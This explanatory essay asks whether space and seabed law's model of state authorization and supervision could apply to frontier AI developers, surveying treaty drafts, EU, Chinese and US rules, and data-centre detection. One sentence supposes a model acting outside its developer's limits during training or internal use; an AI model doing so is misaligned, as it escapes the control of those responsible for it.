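# Would state authorization and supervision, as in space and seabed law, work for frontier AI developers?

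## How do space and seabed law bind private companies through states?

Space law and deep seabed law are branches of international law that bind private companies through governments. A company that wants to launch a satellite, or explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters, needs a state to permit the activity, supervise it and answer to other states for its own part in it. The founding texts are the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Governments adopted the Convention in 1982, and it has applied since 1994 together with an agreement that changed much of its part on mining.

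A treaty might bind frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, in the same way. Whether it could depends on the details of space law and seabed law, which differ from each other more than a short description suggests.

### Private conduct and the state

Treaties bind the states that join them, not companies, whose duties come from national law. International law also does not ordinarily attribute a company's conduct to its home state, meaning treat it as the state's own. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that drafted the standard rules on attribution, defined it narrowly. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs of government and of those who act under their direction, instigation or control. The Commission observed in its 2001 commentary that the conduct of every person and corporation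 linked to a state by nationality, residence or incorporation could in theory be attributed to it. International law avoids this, partly to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

The Commission's example is the Tellini case of 1923. Gunmen on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the border between Greece and Albania. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal. Greece could therefore be at fault for poor policing, but the murders were not acts of the Greek state.

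Treaties can change this starting point in two ways. They can make the state answer for a company's activity as if it were the state's own, or they can require the state to control the company without attributing the company's conduct to the state. Suppose a state has a strict licensing law and enforces it well, but a company breaks a treaty rule by deceiving the inspectors. The state has breached the treaty under the first arrangement but not under the second, because it met its duty to control the company. Space law, on the prevailing reading, combines the two arrangements, while seabed law relies on the duty to control.

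### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

Article VI, the treaty's rule on companies, grew out of a Cold War compromise. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow private firms. The compromise allowed them but made a government responsible for each one. Jack Wright Nelson's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) quotes two NASA lawyers of the period, who recalled that the article came almost verbatim from the Soviet draft and that the American delegate asked for only one small change in wording.

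Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (United Nations, 2002), states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out, and for "assuring" that those activities conform to the treaty. The activities of non-governmental entities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Each of the three key phrases has caused trouble.

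How far Article VI makes states responsible for private conduct depends on the meaning of "national activities". The dominant reading comes from the jurist Bin Cheng, and *Interpretation as Creation* (Stotler, 2025) reconstructs how he reached it. Treaties often oblige states to "ensure" that private parties comply, which normally creates only a duty of care. Article VI has such a clause, but the word "and" joins it to a separate statement that states bear responsibility for the activities themselves. Cheng argued that this statement must add something, because if "national activities" meant only what a state does or directs, it would repeat ordinary international law and the mention of non-governmental entities would be pointless. His conclusion, which he called "almost revolutionary", was that a state answers directly for all space activities within its jurisdiction, unless another state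 has a stronger claim to jurisdiction.

Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, has made the most thorough case against this. Applying the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for interpreting treaties, he read "national activities" to mean activities of the nation, so that the phrase covers a private mission only if the general rules would attribute it to the state anyway. Critics say this reading leaves a loophole, because the duty to assure conformity also applies to "national activities" and purely private missions might then escape the treaty's substantive rules. Nelson doubts the loophole would matter much in practice. A state cannot lawfully authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do, so a government that licensed an arms maker to test weapons on the Moon would breach the treaty under either reading.

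State practice favours Cheng's reading. As Stotler notes, the 1979 Moon Agreement repeats the rule and expressly refers to non-governmental entities under a state's jurisdiction, and New Zealand requires permits even for launches overseas. Still, for decades lawyers have applied the same rules of interpretation to the same sentence and reached opposite conclusions. The drafters of an AI treaty would do better to state explicitly whether a developer's breach counts as the state's breach.

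"Authorization and continuing supervision" is easier to understand but no more precise. Authorization is permission in advance, and continuing supervision is monitoring and enforcement for as long as the activity lasts. The treaty defines neither term and sets no minimum content for a licence, and states have implemented the requirement differently. By 2018, Britain and France had laws covering all space activities, while the United States licensed specific activities separately, with one agency responsible for satellite transmissions, another for photography of the Earth from orbit, and a third for launches and re-entries. The United States had no dedicated licence for much of what companies planned to do in orbit, such as servicing satellites.

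The treaty also does not define "appropriate State Party". Most national space laws cover activities from the state's territory and those of its citizens and companies anywhere. *Outer Space Liability for Damages* points out that a single private mission can therefore have more than one appropriate state. Liability for damage follows a separate test under Article VII, which places it on the states that launch an object, procure its launch, or provide the territory or facility for it (the "launching states").

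The gaps in American licensing led to a sharper dispute over whether Article VI binds a company before its government has passed a law. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, has acted as though it may. In 1999 it withheld a favourable review from a company planning a nuclear-powered space tug because no agency would have had power over the tug in orbit. In 2016 it cleared the lunar company Moon Express, reasoning that it could hold the firm to the statements in its application and that this would count as continuing supervision.

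Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, argues that the agency had no such power. In American law, a treaty is enforceable as federal law only if it is "self-executing", meaning that it needs no further legislation. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court relied mainly on the treaty's wording to decide this. Montgomery reads "shall require" in Article VI as a promise of future action. She adds that what form authorization takes, how often supervision occurs and which activities need it are policy choices for Congress. The chief American negotiator, Arthur Goldberg, told the Senate in 1967 that only the provisions he had identified were self-executing, and Article VI was not among them.

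Montgomery's argument about domestic law is strong, but she acknowledges that it does not affect the international duty. One of the NASA lawyers had written in 1967 that Article VI would prohibit strictly private, unregulated activity "as a matter of treaty obligation". Both positions can be right, because a company may be acting lawfully under domestic law while its government is breaching the treaty. Montgomery is less convincing when she adds that each state may choose which activities to supervise, since the second sentence of Article VI contains no exceptions. In a country with a similar constitutional rule, an AI treaty modelled on Article VI would put no enforceable duty on a developer until the legislature acted.

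### Contractor, sponsoring state, Authority

Under Article 137 of the Law of the Sea Convention, no state may claim any part of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the Convention calls the Area. Rights in the Area's minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental organisation, acts on mankind's behalf. Every party to the Convention is automatically a member of the Authority. The Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) counts 169 states and the European Union as parties.

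In April 2008, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc., sponsored by the small Pacific island state of Nauru, applied to the Authority to explore for polymetallic nodules, the metal-rich lumps that lie on parts of the deep ocean floor. Under Article 153, a company must have the nationality of a state party or be effectively controlled by such a state or its nationals, and the state must also sponsor it. Nauru's questions about its own exposure led to an advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), which found that no state has to sponsor its companies. The Convention requires a deliberate act of sponsorship because nationality and control alone would not secure compliance.

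An applicant with a sponsor submits a plan of work. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission reviews it, the Council approves it, and the plan then takes the form of a contract between the company and the Authority. The contract gives the company security of tenure and subjects it to the Authority's rules. The Authority may inspect every installation in the Area that the company uses for the work.

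Article 139 also gives the sponsoring state the "responsibility to ensure" that the company complies, and Annex III, article 4 of the Convention requires it to do so within its legal system. If the company causes damage by breaking the rules, the state is not liable provided that it has adopted laws and taken administrative measures "reasonably appropriate for securing compliance". This is a duty of due diligence, which requires the state to make its best possible efforts but not to guarantee success. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained that treaties use "ensure" this way because it would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every private violation, but unsatisfactory to rely only on the rule that private conduct is not attributed to the state.

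Space law has no counterpart to the Authority, so no international body contracts with satellite operators, sets common licence conditions or sends inspectors. Under the Outer Space Treaty, states inform the United Nations Secretary-General about their activities as far as "feasible and practicable", and they may visit one another's stations on the Moon after giving notice. If the licensing state's space law has a gap, no other rule binds the company on that point, whereas a seabed contractor whose sponsor has weak laws must still follow its contract with the Authority and a common rulebook.

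Responsibility for enforcement is less clear at sea. The Convention makes both the Authority and the sponsoring state responsible for compliance, but it gives little guidance on who does what beyond requiring states to "assist" the Authority, according to *Enforcement of Deep-Sea Mining Regulations at Sea* (Lily, Davis Mattis and colleagues, 2024). Another government can also be involved, because a vessel on the high seas is under the exclusive jurisdiction of the state where it is registered, known as its flag state. Nauru's contractor, for example, has used vessels registered in Denmark and Malta. Lily and colleagues warn that such a flag state could lawfully refuse to let the Authority's inspectors board. The evidence of how this system performs comes from exploration. It is thin for commercial extraction, where it would matter most, because the Authority was still working on its extraction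 rules more than thirty years after its founding.

A chain of this kind also binds companies only through states that have joined it, and the United States has not joined the Convention. In April 2025 it revived a 1980 statute that lets it license seabed mining on its own, and by late January 2026 its regulator had received more than ten applications, according to UiT's *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* (2026). The post argues that Article 139 still reaches much of this activity, because the applicants depend on ships, engineers and parent companies from countries that are parties, and those countries must ensure that their nationals respect the Convention. The 2011 opinion only partly supports this argument, since it read Article 139 as addressing sponsoring states, on the assumption that nobody could mine without a sponsor. American licensing has undone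 that assumption, and no tribunal has yet ruled on the consequences. An AI treaty that one of the main host countries had not joined would face the same difficulty from the start.

### How a frontier model is made and used

Developers train frontier models on specialised chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. They link tens of thousands of these chips or more inside data centres, large buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Some developers own their data centres and others rent from cloud companies, and the building may be in a different country from the developer's headquarters. This computing power is called compute. Engineers measure the compute used in training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

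The central event is the training run, which lasts weeks or months. In its main phase, the chips process a vast quantity of text and other data. The model predicts what comes next in a passage, and software compares the prediction with the real continuation, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Repeating these adjustments many times produces a model that can write, program and reason. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. A model may therefore result from several runs, and its developer can resume training it even after it seemed finished.

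Training a frontier model produces a set of files containing its weights. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model, and running one copy takes a tiny fraction of the hardware that training took. Unlike a rocket or a mining vessel, the weights can pass to someone else while the original stays where it was.

The developer's own staff normally use a model first, testing it and applying it to software and research, sometimes for months before the public hears of it. The developer may then offer access over the internet while keeping the weights on servers it controls, which lets it monitor use and withdraw the model. Or it may publish the weights, after which it has no practical way to recall them. Harm can arise at any stage. During training or internal use, a model may act outside the limits its developer set. A thief may take the weights, or a customer may misuse the product.

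### Four tests for the comparison

State authorization and supervision depend on conditions that the drafters of space and seabed law could partly take for granted. Each of these conditions needs to be checked for frontier AI.

A government can supervise only what it can observe. Space launches are easy to see and still fairly few. Völkerrechtsblog puts the rate for 2025 at one every 28 hours, or a little over 300 a year. A seabed contractor has to keep ships and equipment at a site named in its contract. An AI training run takes place indoors, and from outside it may look like any other heavy use of computers.

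Licensing also requires a definable act. Even for mining, the 2011 opinion had to settle that lifting minerals to the surface and draining them at sea are "activities in the Area", while processing them on land is not. For AI, the licensed act could be, for example, starting a training run, using the model internally or releasing it, and a licence for one would not automatically cover the risks of the others.

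It must be clear which state is responsible for a company. Seabed law makes this clear because the sponsoring state identifies itself in a formal document before work begins. Space law is less clear, as the difficulty of identifying the "appropriate" state shows. An AI developer with headquarters in one country, rented chips in a second and customers everywhere could have several potentially responsible states, or none that acts if each government defers to another.

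A state that licenses companies needs a reason to be strict. Space law provides one, because a launching state can owe compensation for damage caused by a private rocket. Under seabed law, a sponsoring state risks less, because it is not liable if it has adopted reasonable laws and measures. A government with a leading AI developer on its territory gains investment, tax revenue and perhaps military advantage when the company moves quickly, while much of the damage from a dangerous model could fall on other countries.

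## How close do AI laws and treaty proposals come to this model?

No treaty requires states to authorize and supervise frontier AI developers, and no government applies the full space or seabed model to them domestically. Several treaty proposals include large parts of the model, and existing laws include smaller parts. For example, the European Union supervises developers but does not license them, and China screens AI services before public release but does not screen training.

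The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, requires little of governments in regulating private companies. (The Council is a 46-country organisation, separate from the European Union, that works mainly on human rights.) Under Article 3, a party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity it need only "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures" of its choice. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the way the convention covers public and private actors to the setting in which governments negotiated it. GPPi (2026), a policy institute in Berlin, considers the convention imperfect but a rare case of international cooperation with concrete results.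 The convention has limited effect on frontier developers, because it does not require advance permission and lets each government decide how closely to supervise them.

### Proposals for an AI treaty

Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, drew on the Outer Space Treaty to make an argument about diplomacy. Verity Harding, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind and a fellow at Cambridge, pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the treaty in the middle of the Cold War, before anyone had walked on the Moon. She thought the treaty's brevity helped, because the drafters settled what they could without waiting until they could predict everything. Her post does not discuss who would license or inspect AI companies, or what would follow a breach.

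Harding also listed private companies among the treaty's blind spots, writing that its drafters never expected non-state actors to have the resources for space exploration. The drafting history suggests otherwise, since Article VI was a compromise over private firms. Harding therefore overlooked the part of the treaty most useful for AI, although she is right that the treaty has no rules on matters such as the sale of assets in space.

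When Quartz, a business news site, covered her argument, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation objected that any fixed set of AI rules would soon be wrong or out of date. He wanted a standing body that could revise them. Seabed law has such a body, the International Seabed Authority, but space law does not.

*International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, described two ways a treaty could regulate companies. It could oblige states to impose its rules through domestic law, or it could place duties on the companies themselves, which is less common in international law. Baker expected the choice to matter less than it might seem, since states would probably still have to enforce the rules and remedy breaches.

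Seabed law binds a mining contractor both through its contract with the International Seabed Authority and through the sponsoring state's duty to make it comply. An AI developer could sign a similar contract with an international agency, but only in return for something it needed. The Authority can offer rights to minerals that nobody may lawfully mine without its approval. An AI agency would have nothing comparable to offer unless governments gave it control over the supply of chips or over access to their markets.

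Baker also surveyed possible treaty controls on particular uses of AI, the development of models, or the chips that development needs. Controls on development could include safety tests before release, advance notice to other governments of a large training run, or a requirement that they approve it. Alternatively, a treaty could have whole jurisdictions assessed against common standards. Requiring foreign approval would go well beyond space law, under which the licensing state decides alone.

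Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examined a framework convention for AI, a treaty that begins with general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Space law developed roughly this way. The 1967 treaty stated a short principle on liability, and a separate 1972 convention supplied the procedure and the standards of fault. The attraction for AI is that governments could commit before they understand the technology well enough to write detailed rules.

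The disadvantage of leaving details to later protocols is delay. Villalobos and Maas note that the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the United Nations climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it, although the agreements on the ozone layer took effect only four months apart. They also expect some governments to treat a vague minimum as all they have to do. They propose a hybrid convention with firm prohibitions from the start wherever states already agree, a list of protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and economic rewards for compliance. An international institution would begin verifying compliance immediately. The duties would fall on states, and most questions about licensing would wait for the protocols.

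Firm prohibitions that describe a technology can quickly become outdated. One proposed prohibition would cover highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Developers now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so that wording could catch ordinary products. A duty to authorize and supervise would probably last longer because it doesn't refer to a particular technology. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty states that duty in a single sentence, and a framework convention could do the same while leaving technical thresholds to a protocol.

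The Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes closer to a working licensing system. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose it in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, after reviewing earlier plans. Most of those plans regulate models whose training uses more than a certain amount of compute, because compute is easier to measure than danger. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The treaty would let AI safety institutes set and revise the threshold. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain, Japan and the United States.

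Above that threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would examine each model periodically during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, states would have to ensure that development paused. The rules would ideally cover government and military projects as well as companies. Inspectors could visit data centres, and Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might be best placed to do this because it would arouse less suspicion than a rival state.

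The scheme amounts to continuing supervision with a power to stop the work. It also resembles authorization, since a developer could continue only if the institute was convinced that the risk was acceptable. An institute is unlikely to be able to judge that reliably. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that Britain's institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Other governments might also have to rely on the home institute's findings, because an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own jurisdiction. The proposal gives states "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement but sets no penalty for a government that declines to order a pause.

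The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, which it expects would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft agreement to that end. Under Article I, each party refrains from developing superintelligence and "prohibits and prevents" its development within its borders and jurisdiction. The agreement would bind companies only through their governments, as space law does.

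However, the content of the duty is quite different. The Outer Space Treaty allows private activity under supervision, whereas MIRI's draft would ban the main business of frontier developers by prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took three times that amount.

Authorization applies only to smaller runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A state would first report the training code, the data and the expected compute to a technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could monitor the run, demand copies of the model and order a pause. To make evasion harder, the draft requires governments to place every cluster of AI chips above a certain size, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared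 facility open to inspection.

If one party suspects another of cheating, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council may then call for sanctions or require the state to give up hardware. At first the Council would consist of the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, and it would act only by consensus. Each country could therefore block a finding or a surprise inspection against itself. Other parties would then have to rely on a clause that lets any party act alone on credible evidence, with sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. That might deter a small state, but between nuclear powers it is a dangerous substitute for an impartial decision.

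A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and looks more like seabed law. It creates an international agency under a council of fifteen states that decides mostly by majority vote. The agency approves training runs, and a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. This structure would reduce the two powers' control over enforcement and probably make the treaty harder for them to accept.

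The draft does not settle how strict the duty to "prohibit and prevent" is. It could mean that a state is in breach whenever a secret project succeeds, however hard the government tried to stop it. It could also mean only that a state must use all means reasonably available, which is how the International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide in Bosnia's case against Serbia in 2007. Scher and colleagues lean towards the strict reading in their commentary, where they write that a breakout cannot be allowed to happen "even once". If they are right about the danger, a legal finding after the event would be of little use, and the agreement would depend on its inspections and chip limits. Neither their draft nor the Conditional AI Safety Treaty requires a state to compensate others for damage, as a launching state must under space law.

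### What governments require in December 2026

Existing national rules for frontier developers mostly provide for supervision or disclosure, and few require authorization. The United States, which has the most leading developers, still relies largely on voluntary cooperation.

**Supervision in the European Union.** The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, since August 2025. It directly binds any company that places such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and a developer outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there. All providers must prepare technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of a model with systemic risk must also test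 it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear of a large training run before it ends, but the developer does not have to wait for an answer or get the Commission's permission to release the model.

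The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate models itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come close to the continuing supervision that space law requires, but they work best while the developer still controls the weights. The Act also does not cover a model that a company uses only internally outside Europe.

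China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, come closest to requiring a licence. A company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must first complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This is formally a filing requirement, but in practice regulators examine the service before its launch, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes lists of services that have completed the process.

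The assessment mainly covers the content a service may generate. A 2024 technical standard called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and required acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. The first risk category it listed was content that violates "core socialist values". The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without this approval. A treaty to prevent weight theft or loss of control would require China to license something else, though it already has officials and procedures for reviewing models.

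Two American states, California and New York, have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. They must notify the state's emergency office of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which many other rules don't cover.

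SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own published plan, but it sets no safety standard that a model must meet. The 2016 clearance of Moon Express also relied on the company's own statements. Such promises can give regulators a basis for real supervision, but each company decides how much to promise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, New York moved closer to California's disclosure approach, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither state could join a treaty in its own right. The federal government would be responsible internationally for American developers, even if the only laws binding them were those of California and New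 York.

In the United States, a federal executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to frontier models before release. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described the arrangements as nearly complete. It was still unclear how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models and whether companies could really decline. By December, the newsletter Transformer was treating the practice as close to licensing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does.

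If so, American developers face something like authorization without a licensing statute. A government can put strong pressure on companies this way, particularly those that want its contracts or goodwill. But other countries could not rely on the arrangement, since it may change with the president's priorities. It is also uncertain whether voluntary arrangements could ever satisfy a duty of due diligence.

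In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate accord with the White House on their internal controls, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation, built on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, called it a "nonbinding accord". On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set its first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

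Outside auditors could reveal a lot, but the developers choose and pay them, whereas the seabed Authority sends its own inspectors. Scholefield and colleagues would also use private auditors, but only for security and governance. They would leave the assessment of the most dangerous capabilities to public bodies.

### Bills before the US Congress

Congress could turn some of this into law, though it has been slow. Legislators had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor when Saxena (2026) wrote *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* a few days later.

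The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill Obernolte introduced in July relied on transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte's formal support.

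By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

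The MONITOR Act would create authorization in the full sense, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models. The Act falls short of Article VI because its approval requirement covers release but not internal use.

The SAFE AI Act would intervene earlier. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government's AI testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models became more capable, or cap the inputs used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three, but object that most of it would take effect only after 18 months.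 The exception is emergency orders to halt, which would be available almost at once.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That is closer to an emergency injunction than to a licence, because a developer could proceed unless the government won its case. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

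Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses. If one of the stronger bills became law, it would fill in advance the kind of statutory gap that troubled American space regulators.

The table compares the main regimes and proposals with space and seabed law.

| Regime | Who has duties | Permission in advance | Supervision | Consequence of a breach |
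|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space law | States, which regulate companies through national law | From the "appropriate" state | By the same state | State responsibility; launching states pay for damage |
| Seabed law | States, and contractors under a contract | Sponsorship by a state, then approval by the Authority | By the sponsoring state and the Authority | Contractor liable for damage; sponsoring state liable only if it failed in its own duties |
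| Framework convention (proposal) | States | Mostly left to protocols, with some outright bans | By an international institution | Mostly left to protocols |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (proposal) | States | No separate licence, but an institute must accept the risk | By safety institutes and accredited auditors | States ensure that unsafe development pauses |
| MIRI draft (proposal) | States | American and Chinese approval for medium-sized training runs; a ban on larger ones | By a technical body and national inspectors | Sanctions; force as a last resort |
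| EU AI Act | Companies | None | By the European Commission | Fines, restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| China's Interim Measures | Companies | Assessment and filing before public release | By internet regulators | Penalties or suspension of the service |
| California's SB 53 | Companies | None | Limited to reports and published plans | Fines |
| White House commitments | Six companies, voluntarily | None | By auditors whom the companies hire | No legal penalty |
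| MONITOR Act (bill) | Companies | Approval before release | By independent verification organisations and a regulator | Government can block the model |

No law or treaty now in force for frontier AI combines advance permission with a duty owed to other states. The EU and Chinese rules bind companies, but if the EU or China stopped enforcing them, it would not be breaking a promise to another government.

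### Agreements between governments

Governments made several joint statements about AI in the autumn of 2026, but none requires states to authorize and supervise AI developers. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to arrange outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Because companies signed alongside governments, it is also unclear whether France, for example, must act if a French developer ignores the Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

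The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have instead talked to each other. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, President Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control", as quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). An incident channel could be valuable in a crisis, but it does not commit either government to license or inspect its developers.

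On 23 November the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That would be very fast compared with earlier treaties. Baker notes that governments took more than ten years to get from their first United Nations discussions on supervising nuclear material to the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

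Space law moved faster from a non-binding text to a binding rule. In December 1963, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles under which private activities in space would require "authorization and continuing supervision by the State concerned". A little over three years later, negotiators put the rule into the Outer Space Treaty almost unchanged. The Paris Call and the statements from Shenzhen contain no such rule for negotiators to copy.

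## Can governments see a training run as they see a launch or a mining site?

How much governments can see of AI training, compared with a launch or a mine, depends on whether they are looking at the data centre, the computation inside it or the resulting model. Outsiders can find a large data centre fairly easily but can learn very little about an unreleased model.

A government's legal position also affects what it can see. The licensing state, which has a duty to authorize and supervise the company, can demand records and send inspectors. Other states need to know whether it is fulfilling that duty, but they often have only satellites, public documents and their intelligence services.

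### Launches and mines

A rocket launch is very hard to hide. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust, and radars and telescopes then track what the rocket leaves in orbit. But a government cannot tell from watching a launch whether everything on board had permission. In January 2018, an Indian rocket carried four tiny satellites for Swarm Technologies, an American start-up. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellite transmissions, had refused to approve them because it doubted that others could track objects so small. The commission fined the company $900,000 after the satellites were already in orbit.

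Conduct in orbit is harder to judge. In July 2020, the United States and Britain accused Russia of testing an anti-satellite weapon after one of its satellites, Kosmos 2543, released a small object at speed. Russia said it had been inspecting another of its satellites. Tracking data could show where the object went but not what it was for.

A seabed mining ship's radio beacon normally reveals its position, but the mining takes place about 4,000 metres down, where satellites can't observe it. The International Seabed Authority learns about the work largely from the contractor's own annual reports and environmental measurements. When Nauru's contractor tested a nodule collector in the Pacific in 2022, water carrying sediment overflowed from the ship at the surface. The public learned of the overflow the following year from leaked video.

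AI training is more like seabed mining than a space launch. Outsiders can usually locate a large site, but they rely heavily on the operator's account of the work done there.

### Finding the data centres

The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that maps AI data centres around the world. According to its *Methodology*, the first lead usually comes from a news report, a company announcement or an older database. Researchers then check satellite images for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Permits also help. In the United States, for example, backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and how much power they supply.

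Cooling equipment is especially useful because almost all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, measures them, and estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

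The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives an approximate number of chips.

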